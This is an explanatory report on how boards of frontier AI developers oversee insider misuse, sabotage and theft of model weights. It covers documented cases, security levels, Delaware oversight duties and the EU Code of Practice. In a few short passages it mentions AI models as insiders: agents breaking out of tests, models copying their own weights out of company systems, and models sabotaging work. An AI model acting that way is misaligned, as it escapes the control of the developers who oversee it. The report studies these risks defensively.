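# Board oversight of insider misuse, sabotage and model theft at frontier AI developers

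## What insiders can do at a frontier AI developer

Insider risk at a frontier AI developer is the danger that someone with authorised access to the company's models and systems will use it to do harm. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Most of the people with access are engineers and researchers, but contractors, interns and executives have it too. The harm ranges from a spoiled experiment to the loss of a model that could help someone build a weapon. Executives manage this risk day to day, and the board of directors has to satisfy itself that they do it well, often from reports those executives write.

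A board is a small group of people with final authority over a company. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, but it meets only a few times a year and does not run the business. For subjects that need closer attention, it sets up committees of a few directors each, who meet more often, question staff and outside experts, and report back. Management, meaning the chief executive and the managers below, decides which engineers may open which files, buys the monitoring software and investigates suspicious downloads. For insider risk, a manager grants an engineer access to a model, a committee asks how many people have such access and who has tested the controls, and the board decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

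### Weights, internal models and insiders

A developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numerical values that are adjusted during training and determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Staff work with these models well before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives examples of internal use, meaning that a company runs a model in-house before or without releasing it publicly. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April, when it planned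 to give it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The guide's definition of internal use also includes in-house deployment of a released model with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker filters than the public version.

Helpful-only models, which developers keep for research and testing, have the weakest filters because they lack the usual refusals. Anthropic, for example, used a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos Preview in a trial of how far the model could help people with virology protocols, since refusals would have hidden what the model could do. The lack of refusals also makes these versions the most dangerous to leave accessible to many staff.

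An insider, in ordinary usage, is an employee, contractor or executive with authorised access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the US National Insider Threat Task Force, which in 2012 defined the threat as an insider using authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm, so a careless engineer counts as well as a spy. The paper argues that AI models with privileged access also meet this definition, although most existing rules refer only to people. Delaney and colleagues instead treat models that misbehave on their own, such as agents that break out of tests, as a separate threat that can lead to the same outcomes.

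### Misuse, sabotage and theft

Internal misuse, the use of a company's models or systems for a harmful or unauthorised purpose, requires the least access. An employee who can send requests to a strong internal model already has enough, and a helpful-only version will not refuse them. Delaney and colleagues are most concerned about large-scale cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons. Outsiders cannot easily tell how many people at a given company could attempt this. The guide recommends that developers count the staff and contractors at each tier of access, with a separate count for versions with reduced safety filters. It acknowledges that its recommendations on insiders go beyond current industry practice.

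Developers guard against misuse by the public with refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account monitoring. These defences do little against an employee with access to an unfiltered version of the product, because that employee does not have to go through them.

Sabotage is deliberate and often hidden damage to a model, its training, its safety tests or its safeguards. A saboteur must be able to change the training code, the data a model learns from, the simulated tasks on which it practises, or the tests used to decide whether it is safe to release. Researchers and infrastructure engineers have permission to make these changes because their jobs require it. A firewall cannot distinguish a hostile edit from a useful one when both come from an authorised colleague, and a bad training result often has an innocent explanation. Delaney and colleagues warn that the damage could also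 compound, since developers now use models to produce data and judgements for training the next ones, and a fault planted in one model may pass to its successors.

Stealing weights, which security specialists call exfiltration, requires access to the weight files or to a system that can copy them. Fewer people should have this access than have permission to use the model, though the number again varies by company. Under the guide, counts should also include people with access to the weights of retired models that are still capable. A developer cannot switch off a stolen copy as it can a misused account. Whoever holds the copy can train away the safety measures, run the model at any scale, and use it to speed up their own AI research.

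Ordinary network security offers some protection against theft, since a thief has to move large files out. But an outside attacker must first obtain the access an insider already has. Delaney and colleagues think that stealing an internal model from outside is probably no easier than stealing a publicly deployed one, and may be harder. They therefore consider outsiders mainly as partners of an insider, for example an intelligence service that recruits or coerces an employee.

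### Means, motive and opportunity

To judge how likely any of this is, Delaney and colleagues use the criminal investigator's test of means, motive and opportunity. They credit their version to forthcoming work by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Means is the insider's technical ability to cause the harm, including the ability to do it covertly. Motive is the inclination to cause it. Opportunity is the chance to do it undetected, given the permissions, monitoring and other safeguards in place. Harm requires all three, so a company could in principle base its safety argument on ruling out just one. Delaney and colleagues advise against this and ask for evidence on each, so that the whole argument does not fail if the company is wrong about one.

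Stronger internal models make insider misuse, sabotage and model theft harder to rule out. An insider's means are their own skill plus whatever the model adds. An employee who could not find a new flaw in a major operating system may manage it with a model like Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. Delaney and colleagues expect that, as capabilities grow, arguments that insiders lack the means will be the first to fail. Access to an internal model adds little if it gives a would-be attacker no more help than a model anyone can buy. The gap between internal and public models could widen if companies hold back their best research models to avoid helping competitors.

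Insiders' motives change as models become more valuable. A model far ahead of anything on the market is worth more to a foreign government or a criminal group, which gives them more reason to approach people with access to it. Developers can vet staff before hiring and watch for violations of security rules, but according to the guide, even world-class personnel security will not catch everyone, and foreign agents are particularly difficult to find. Employees can also develop grievances or ideological motives years after passing a background check.

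The way AI companies now work can give insiders more opportunity to do harm. A model that automates research needs wide access to code, training systems and computing power, and the staff who direct it gain some of that access. The model may also work faster than people can review. Delaney and colleagues consider arguments that controls limit insiders' opportunity strongest when somebody regularly tests those controls by attacking them, rather than just confirming that they exist.

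The scheme's test for human insiders covers the extra harm that access to an internal model makes possible, and the guide expressly excludes damage that insiders could do by other routes. This limit matters for boards because a saboteur may not need a powerful model. An ordinary account and a few lines of code were enough in most of the cases on public record.

### The cases on public record

The best-documented case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The job gave him authorised access to confidential designs. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), alleges that he uploaded company files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Within weeks of the first upload, Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered him the post of chief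 technology officer. By May 2023 he had also founded his own company, Zhisuan, and was acting as its chief executive. He did not tell Google about his dealings with either company.

According to prosecutors, Google guarded against theft by logging certain data transfers, requiring two-factor authentication, comparing badge records with network log-ins, and limiting sensitive files to staff whose work required them. It first caught Ding after a further upload on 2 December 2023, and questioned him on 8 December. He said he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads, which contained more than 500 files. Camera footage also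 showed that entry records had falsely placed him at his US office while he was in China.

Nineteen months had passed since Ding's first upload. The records that exposed him already existed, but nobody had drawn the right conclusion from them. The December interview did not immediately lead to a wider search either. According to prosecutors' post-trial summary of the evidence in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he did this after signing the statement.

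Prosecutors' estimate of how much Ding took rose during the case, reaching 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages by 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts on 20 August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the trade-secret verdicts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and restitution of more than $189,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*. Ding is appealing, according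 to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors did not charge Google, which told The San Francisco Standard that it had alerted law enforcement, in *Former Google engineer stole confidential AI information for Chinese company, feds say* (2024).

The trade secrets in the case concerned chips, networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of processors into one machine, but not model weights. The case shows that an insider at a leading developer could remove valuable AI secrets over many months. It does not show whether the stricter controls a company may place around weights would have stopped him.

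A second case involved sabotage at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬* (in Chinese), the company told staff in an internal notice that an intern, unhappy with how his team shared out resources, had written and altered code in June and July 2024 to attack model training in a research project. ByteDance dismissed him that August. In October, rumours spread that the attack had hit more than 8,000 processors and cost millions of dollars. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that the company called the rumours exaggerated and said no commercial project had suffered. ByteDance then sued the intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology.

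The intern, Tian Keyu, at first denied the attack and blamed another intern. He has since given a milder account. In a Bloomberg interview summarised in ITHome's *挑战李飞飞* (in Chinese), he admitted shutting down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and said this was wrong. The court found that he had breached his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, one sixteenth of the damages ByteDance had sought, and to forfeit his wages. ByteDance has not publicly explained how it found the interference. UDN relays an unconfirmed report that training results rose and fell and engineers could not find the cause. If that is accurate, sabotage can look to engineers like a training run that is going badly.

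Chinese prosecutors have since publicised a more destructive case, at a Beijing technology company that no source describes as a frontier developer. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026, in Chinese) reports that an engineer used an old password, which still worked, to log in to a cluster of servers that his department had already told staff to vacate. He had agreed to run an acquaintance's model on the company's machines, and to make storage space for it he set a command to delete another department's files. Maintenance staff noticed 17 hours later, after the command had deleted 89 terabytes, including training material and the company's own models. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months, and his appeal failed. His misuse of computing power led to the destruction, so a company that records the two separately could miss the connection.

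An insider can change a chatbot's behaviour by editing its system prompt, a text file of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of each conversation. In February 2025 users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered an instruction in its prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who then led engineering, said that an employee had made the change without asking for approval, and xAI reversed it. On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review of prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

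Both accounts come from xAI. The company did not name the person responsible for the May change, and outsiders cannot tell from its statement how senior that person was. This omission matters more if the insider is a top executive. Users caught both changes quickly because Grok answers in public. The public would not see the effects of an altered instruction in a model that only employees use.

xAI has also alleged theft. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer in federal court in California, claiming that he had copied confidential material about Grok before leaving and had arranged to join OpenAI. A judge soon issued a temporary order that restricted his work on generative AI for competitors. A complaint sets out one party's version, and an early order of this kind does not decide whether it is true, so the suit is much weaker evidence than the verdict against Ding.

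The motives in these cases, which include greed, a quarrel over resources and a side job, are familiar from any industry, and no insider has been shown to have acted for a government. The public record also contains no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by the developer's own staff, no catastrophic misuse of an internal model by an employee, and no deliberate corruption of a safety test by a human insider. The closest cases of lost weights involve people outside the developer. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, said that a customer's employee had leaked an older model.

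The lack of public reports is weak evidence that such things have not happened. A company whose weights are copied still has the original, so it may not notice the theft, and sabotage can look like a bug. Firms that discover an insider have commercial reasons to settle the matter quietly, and cases mostly become public when somebody prosecutes or sues. Even Delaney and colleagues, who advocate more reporting, recommend that developers send regulators the details of their insider defences in a confidential annex, because publishing them would help the next insider. Models that can give serious help with a cyberattack are also recent, so there has been little time for anyone to misuse them. The lack of reports is stronger evidence against conspicuous events. People would probably have noticed if a thief had put a leading company's newest model on the open internet, but a government that kept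 a stolen copy to itself would leave no such trace.

### Security levels and the sophisticated insider

Since past cases reveal so little, developers and their critics tend to ask which attackers a company's defences could stop. They usually use the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues that RAND, a US research organisation, published in May 2024. It sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably withstand.

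| RAND level | Attacker the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with little money or skill |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The scale places insiders at level 3, alongside criminal syndicates, which fits an engineer acting alone on a grievance. If an intelligence service recruits the same engineer, it adds money, tools and patience, and the company then faces a level 4 or 5 attack that starts from inside. The scale concerns the theft of weights, and a company that guards its weight files very well could still have little protection against an employee who misuses a helpful-only model or tampers with a test.

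It is hard to tell from outside where developers stand on the scale in 2026, because they mostly publish aims. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that safeguards need to be robust to malicious actors "either internal or external", but gives no measure of how close the company is to that goal. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework describes possible mitigations for high-stakes internal deployments, focusing mainly on models that might undermine human control.

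Anthropic has been more specific about what it cannot do. ASL-3, one of its AI Safety Levels, is the standard for models that might give real help to someone building a weapon. Anthropic set it out in 2023 and first put it into force in May 2025. In its Risk Report of February 2026, which Delaney and colleagues quote, the company placed sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3 and wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The guide gives employees working with a nation's intelligence service as an example of such insiders. ASL-3 belongs to Anthropic's own scale, so despite the shared number, a company can meet it without claiming to stop every insider that RAND's researchers had in mind at level 3.

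Directors learn more from this admission than from a general assurance, because the company has strong commercial reasons to sound secure and still identifies an attacker its controls may not stop. A board told only that the company meets ASL-3 could easily assume the insider problem is solved. If directors also know about the exclusion, they can ask how many employees are in a position to do what the standard does not cover, and whether all of them need to be.

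## Directors' legal duty to oversee insider risk

Asking such questions is also part of a director's legal duty, though shareholders seldom win cases against directors who failed to ask. Delaware, where most large American developers or their parent companies are registered, imposes a duty of oversight, which requires directors to set up a reporting system for serious risks and act on its warnings.

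Delaware courts distinguish carelessness, which breaches a director's duty of care, from disloyalty, which includes acting in bad faith. A Delaware company's charter may exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most do. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability, explains that these exemptions do not cover disloyalty. The duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty, so shareholders who sue over poor oversight must show bad faith, however large the loss.

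### Two ways to fail

The duty took shape in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), in which Chancellor Allen was reviewing a proposed settlement. Caremark, a health-services company, had faced a four-year investigation into allegations that its employees broke health-care law, including by paying doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders blamed the directors for not noticing. Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that accurate and timely information about legal compliance and business performance reaches managers and the board. He thought only a sustained or systematic failure to do this would make them liable.

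The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his test in 2006, in Stone v. Ritter. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees did not file the suspicious-transaction reports required by anti-money-laundering law, according to Quimbee's *Stone v. Ritter*. The court said directors fail in their duty if they set up no reporting system or controls at all, or if they set them up and then consciously fail to monitor them, for instance by ignoring warnings ("red flags"). In both cases the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty. AmSouth's shareholders lost because they had no facts to show that the board knew its controls were inadequate and chose to do nothing, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Stone v. Ritter* (2020).

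Procedural rules add to the difficulty. The claim belongs to the company, which also receives any damages, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder can take that decision away from the board only by showing that at least half of the directors could not decide impartially, usually because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. The complaint must give specific facts. Plaintiffs must find those facts without questioning witnesses or obtaining evidence through the lawsuit, according to *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). They rely instead on company books and records, which shareholders have a limited right to inspect. The outcome of many of these cases therefore depends on board minutes and committee papers.

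### Risks at the centre of the business

For two decades few of these claims survived, but that changed with the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries had sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to VanHofwegen's *Marchand v. Barnhill*, managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, but these allegedly never reached the board, and the board's minutes did not mention them. The board also had no food safety committee, as Willkie's *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand* (2019) notes. The court let the suit go ahead because food safety was the company's most important compliance issue and the directors had apparently made no good-faith effort to oversee it. Lawyers now call this kind of risk "mission critical".

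Blue Bell was privately held, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* points out, so private developers' directors have the duty too. The case also shows that a plaintiff who survives a motion to dismiss can still be far from winning. The trial did not end until March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would probably win, despite testimony that raised doubts about their reporting system.

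Boeing's directors faced a similar claim after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Delaware Court of Chancery allowed shareholders to pursue allegations that the board had failed to monitor aircraft safety, even after the second crash (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid to the company, and a set of reforms. Boeing created an independent safety committee, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and stopped letting one person serve as both chair and chief executive.

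In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew off a Boeing aircraft at about 15,000 feet, because workers had removed four bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the new claim on 13 August in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. By then the board discussed safety at every meeting, and its safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The plaintiffs had devoted 95 pages of their complaint to routine reports to directors and treated nearly every one as a red flag.

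Zurn held that a red flag must give directors notice that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and that the harm that follows must resemble the warning. She used the term "yellow flags" for reports such as those that workers had wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. Managers told a committee in 2023 that their remedies had brought no meaningful improvement, but they had investigated the causes and were training staff. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) describes the opinion as among the most detailed accounts a Delaware court has given of adequate oversight. The opinion weakens the argument that an AI developer's board creates evidence for a future plaintiff when it asks for detailed bad news. Frequent reports on aircraft safety and manufacturing quality helped Boeing's directors, even though they were often discouraging.

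The duty also applies to executives. In 2023 the Court of Chancery recognised that officers owe a duty of oversight within their own areas, as Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* recounts. The case concerned McDonald's head of human resources, whom the company had dismissed amid allegations of sexual misconduct and a poor workplace culture. Officers must try in good faith to set up information systems and must report red flags to the board. A developer's head of security who learned that somebody had copied model weights, and deliberately kept it from the directors, could therefore face a claim. In September 2025 the court largely refused to dismiss claims against both directors and officers of Teligent, a drug company, over its compliance with federal drug regulation, according to Bonadurer, writing for the law firm Jenner & Block.

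### Security breaches and business risk

Blue Bell, Boeing and Teligent operated under detailed safety regulation. Delaware's judges have been much less willing to hold directors liable when criminals attack the company itself. In October 2021 Vice Chancellor Lori Will dismissed a suit over the theft of customer data from Marriott, the hotel group. She accepted that the duty could in principle extend to cybersecurity, but Marriott was the victim of a crime, and the plaintiffs had not shown that its directors knowingly let it break the law. The D&O Diary (2022) counts this and the later SolarWinds suit as two failed attempts to bring cybersecurity under the duty.

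The board of SolarWinds, whose software manages other companies' computer networks, paid less attention to cybersecurity. Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's software updates, potentially affecting up to 18,000 customers, and its shares lost almost 40% of their value. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022) takes its account of the board from the complaint, which the judge had to accept as true at that stage. The full board never discussed cybersecurity between the company's stock-market listing in October 2018 and the discovery of the attack in December 2020. One committee received one briefing, in February 2019, and a follow-up discussion never took place. An outsider had also warned technical staff that the company was using the password "solarwinds123".

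Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock nevertheless dismissed the suit, and the state's supreme court affirmed in 2023. Two committees were responsible for the subject, so a minimal reporting system existed. He regarded the briefing as oversight and found no sign that the board had needed to act on it. A former security specialist had complained to managers about weaknesses, but the plaintiffs did not allege that the directors had heard about the complaint.

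Glasscock also relied on a distinction between business risk and breach of positive law, meaning binding statutes and regulations. Directors may not decide to break the law, but they may decide how much risk to take in pursuit of profit, and judges are wary of reassessing that decision once it has gone wrong. Unless a statute or regulation sets a standard, how much a company spends on protecting itself from criminals is a business decision. The shareholders cited federal guidance on disclosing cyber risks and a stock exchange's guide for directors, but Glasscock found that neither set binding rules on how to run security. He still called cybersecurity mission critical for online service providers and could imagine liability for business risk in an extreme case, though no Delaware judge had yet imposed it.

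When an insider steals model weights, the developer is the victim, as in the Marriott case, but it also hired the thief and gave them access. Glasscock doubted that a crime by outsiders was closely enough connected to the board, and that doubt has less force when the thief is an employee. Cohen & Gresser's *Delaware Chancery Court Sends a Clear Message* reports that Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick accepted that widespread sexual misconduct inside a company can support an oversight claim. The plaintiffs in that suit alleged that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings, a property services company, had ignored warnings about such misconduct. That misconduct harmed other people and created legal risks for the company. An employee who used an internal model to attack a hospital would present a similar problem, but a thief who quietly sold the weights might harm only the company, at least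 at first.

### Whether AI safety statutes change the answer

The SolarWinds plaintiffs had no binding security rule to point to, but some now apply to AI developers. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, which must cover the security of unreleased weights. Stanford Law School's post argues that the statute and Delaware's duty now bear on the same boards. The post is about AI systems that improve their own code, but its argument applies equally to human insiders. If a developer promises in its framework that only a small team can copy the weights, but its directors know that hundreds of people can, the directors are tolerating a breach of the statute. After SolarWinds, Jenner & Block's *Evolving Caremark Duties Related to Cybersecurity Risks* similarly advised directors to make sure that their companies comply with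 any binding cybersecurity obligations.

Even with the statute, a shareholder must still prove bad faith. The Stanford post itself treats a failure to report to the California authorities as only one fact among others. A company may also follow its framework fully and still lose its weights to a determined employee, in which case the shareholder faces the same problem as the plaintiffs in SolarWinds. And because developers write their own frameworks, they can make them vague, which makes a violation hard to allege. A greater risk of being sued may even encourage companies to promise less. Voluntary codes and pledges do not solve these problems, since they have the same weakness as the guidance that Glasscock rejected.

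So the new statutes help in the few cases where directors knew that the company was breaking a specific obligation. The post treats it as bad faith when directors know of SB 53 and ignore it, but as a governance problem when their lawyer never told them about it. But a board that arranges not to hear about its legal obligations still risks a claim that it deliberately had no reporting system.

It is still uncertain how judges will apply these rules to an AI developer. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that by May 2026 no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk. An Adobe shareholder sued current and former directors and officers in a federal court in California on 24 April 2026, but that dispute is about copyrighted training material, according to The D&O Diary (2026), and has little to do with insider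 risk.

### Two boards and one theft

Suppose a researcher at a Delaware company copies the weights of an unreleased model and sells them. The company loses customers, and a shareholder sues the directors.

If a frontier AI developer's board had never discussed who can access the model weights, a shareholder who inspected the minutes would compare the directors to Blue Bell's. JD Supra's commentary on that case suggests that judges may infer a breach when regular board reports contain no information on an intrinsically critical compliance issue. The directors would point to SolarWinds, where the directors won even though the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. If a committee was responsible for security and had received even one briefing on it, they would probably win. If no committee was responsible and no director had ever received a security report, the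 shareholder would have a better case, but would still need facts suggesting that the directors knew they had to oversee the risk and deliberately failed to do so. A memo from the company's lawyer explaining what SB 53 requires on weight security would be valuable evidence of that knowledge.

At another company, internal auditors warn the board's audit committee eight months before the theft. They report that 300 employees can copy the weights, although the published framework allows 40, and that nobody reviews the download logs. The minutes record that the committee "noted" the report. Nobody acts, and the thief is one of the 260 people who should not have had access. This is a much stronger claim, because the warning was specific, reached directors, described a breach of a binding obligation and concerned the weakness the thief used. Hughes v. Hu, a 2020 case described in the Stanford post,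 offers some support. The audit committee of Kandi Technologies, a maker of electric vehicle parts, had received auditors' warnings about irregular transactions for years and failed to act. The judge let the claim proceed.

Small changes in the facts could still defeat the claim. If managers had told the committee that they were removing access, and reported slow progress each quarter, the directors would resemble Boeing's in 2026. If the auditors had only rated insider threats as "high", their finding might count as a warning of a general risk. If the report had reached only the head of security, the directors could say that they never knew, though the head of security might then be held responsible. A theft by one of the 40 authorised people would weaken the link between the warning and the loss.

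The shareholder would need such facts about at least half of the board. If only three of nine directors sat on the audit committee and none of the others saw the report, the other six could usually decide impartially whether the company should sue, and the court would dismiss the case. At trial, the shareholder would have to prove that the directors knew they had to act, consciously failed to do so, and thereby caused the loss.

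### Public benefit corporations and other states

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware's statute requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which runs OpenAI's business, are both Delaware PBCs. This status gives directors more freedom to pay for security that may never earn a return, because they do not have to justify every decision by its effect on profit. PBC directors also have the ordinary duty of oversight.

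The balancing duty is hard to enforce. Shareholders may sue over it only if they together own at least 2% of the company. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At a private company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI Group, owns enough to sue, but most employees with shares do not. Members of the public have no claim, even if a stolen model harms them. A small shareholder can still bring an ordinary oversight suit, which has no 2% threshold, so PBC status adds little to what shareholders could already do about lax security.

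Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. Meta was also one in July 2025, when its shareholders took an $8 billion oversight claim to trial in Delaware. CLS Blue Sky Blog describes the case as perhaps the first of its kind involving a public company's director. The parties settled on the second day of trial.

The main exception is xAI, which Elon Musk set up in Nevada. SpaceX, his rocket company, bought it in early 2026, two years after moving from Delaware to Texas. Nevada's statute generally makes directors liable for damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Texas adopted a similar rule in 2025 for listed companies and others that opt in, and it lets many of them require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, of up to 3%, before they can sue. Skadden (2026) notes that other states have been trying to attract companies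 by arguing that Delaware is too hard on directors. If the company whose audit committee "noted" the security warning left Delaware for a state with such rules, its shareholders could lose the claim that directors consciously disregarded a security risk, unless the directors' inaction was also intentional misconduct or a knowing breach of law.

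## What AI laws, codes and pledges ask of boards

Delaware's judges treat binding rules very differently from guidance, so an AI developer's directors need to know which AI rules bind the company and how far those rules cover insiders. For an American developer in late 2026, the main ones are the European Union's AI Act, with a Code of Practice on how to comply with it, and statutes in California and New York. Six companies have also signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge. The Code and the Accord both assign duties to a board committee, but the Accord's wording covers the behaviour of models rather than staff. The two state statutes cover theft and tampering by insiders but leave the company to decide almost entirely what role its board plays.

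### The board's role in the European Code

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that the models could cause to public health, safety or society. These companies must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity. The article does not specify how a company should organise itself to do this.

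The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, provides much of the detail. A company may sign the Code or show compliance with the Act another way, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance. The European Commission (2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories of the whole Code, and xAI as a signatory of the safety chapter only. Meta declined to sign.

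Commitment 8 of the chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four jobs: overseeing how the company manages the risk, owning the risk, monitoring it, and giving assurance that the arrangement works. Signatories must allocate these jobs across the company, from operational teams up to the "management body in its supervisory function". In an American company, this means the board of directors in its role of overseeing the executives.

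The Code presumes that a company has met this requirement if it divides responsibilities as follows. A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, oversees the company's processes. The executives who run research and products own the risks that their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and cannot also run research or product development. The head of internal audit, or someone in a similar post, reports to the board on whether the controls are adequate, with help from outside assessors where appropriate. Smaller companies may assign oversight to a single director.

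A company can depart from this arrangement and try to persuade regulators that its own structure is suitable. It can also assign oversight to "another suitable independent body", so the overseers need not be directors. The Code does not specify how often the overseers should meet, what expertise they need or which reports they should see.

It is firmer about resources. Signatories must ensure that their management bodies oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for systemic risk. If managers refused to give internal auditors the logs showing who had downloaded the model weights, the board would have trouble showing that it had overseen this allocation.

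### Insiders in the European Code

The committee's job under Commitment 8 includes insiders, although the commitment does not mention them, because the committee oversees the company's measures against systemic risk, which the Code's glossary defines to include security. Commitment 6 requires signatories to keep the risks from unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft of a model at an acceptable level, from development until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A retired model still on the company's servers therefore remains covered. Commitment 6 exempts any model less capable than one whose weights the public can already download.

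Signatories must also set a Security Goal that states which attackers their defences should stop, and these must include insiders. The Code defines insider threats broadly, as hostile operations by people, AI models or AI systems with access to sensitive resources, and accidental leaks of a model. Its examples include senior management (and so the chief executive), senior researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies inside the company, and models that copy their own weights out of the company's systems.

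Under the Code, a company should expect outside attackers to be roughly ten experienced professionals who start with no access and spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The Code has no such measure for insiders, so each company decides how skilled and well supported an insider its defences should withstand. The choice matters because, as Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 Risk Report, the company's ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders. The Code includes industrial spies among its examples, so a signatory that left them out of its Security Goal would need to explain why. It is less clear whether a signatory could leave out an employee with the full support of an intelligence service.

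Appendix 4.4 of the Code lists protections against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by models. These protections include background checks on staff and contractors who can access the model weights, sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can do), and checks for tampering with training data. A company may replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

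The Code covers misuse by staff less clearly than theft. An employee who is allowed to use a helpful-only model and uses it to plan a cyberattack has not obviously gained unauthorised access to anything. A signatory must still consider this danger, because the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safety measures. Before a release, the signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes the versions in use and how their risks differ. It must also describe its Security Goal and explain how its defences meet that goal, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's report on securing weights.

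The Code counts the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. For any such breach, the company must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that its model was involved. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The Code defines theft as access or transfer by the model itself or by "an unauthorised actor", which leaves some room to argue about an employee who was allowed to open the files but not to copy them. None of these reports has to go to the board, though a committee could easily ask for copies.

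The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The company would pay the fine, not its directors. The fine would be for breaching the Act, since the Code is voluntary.

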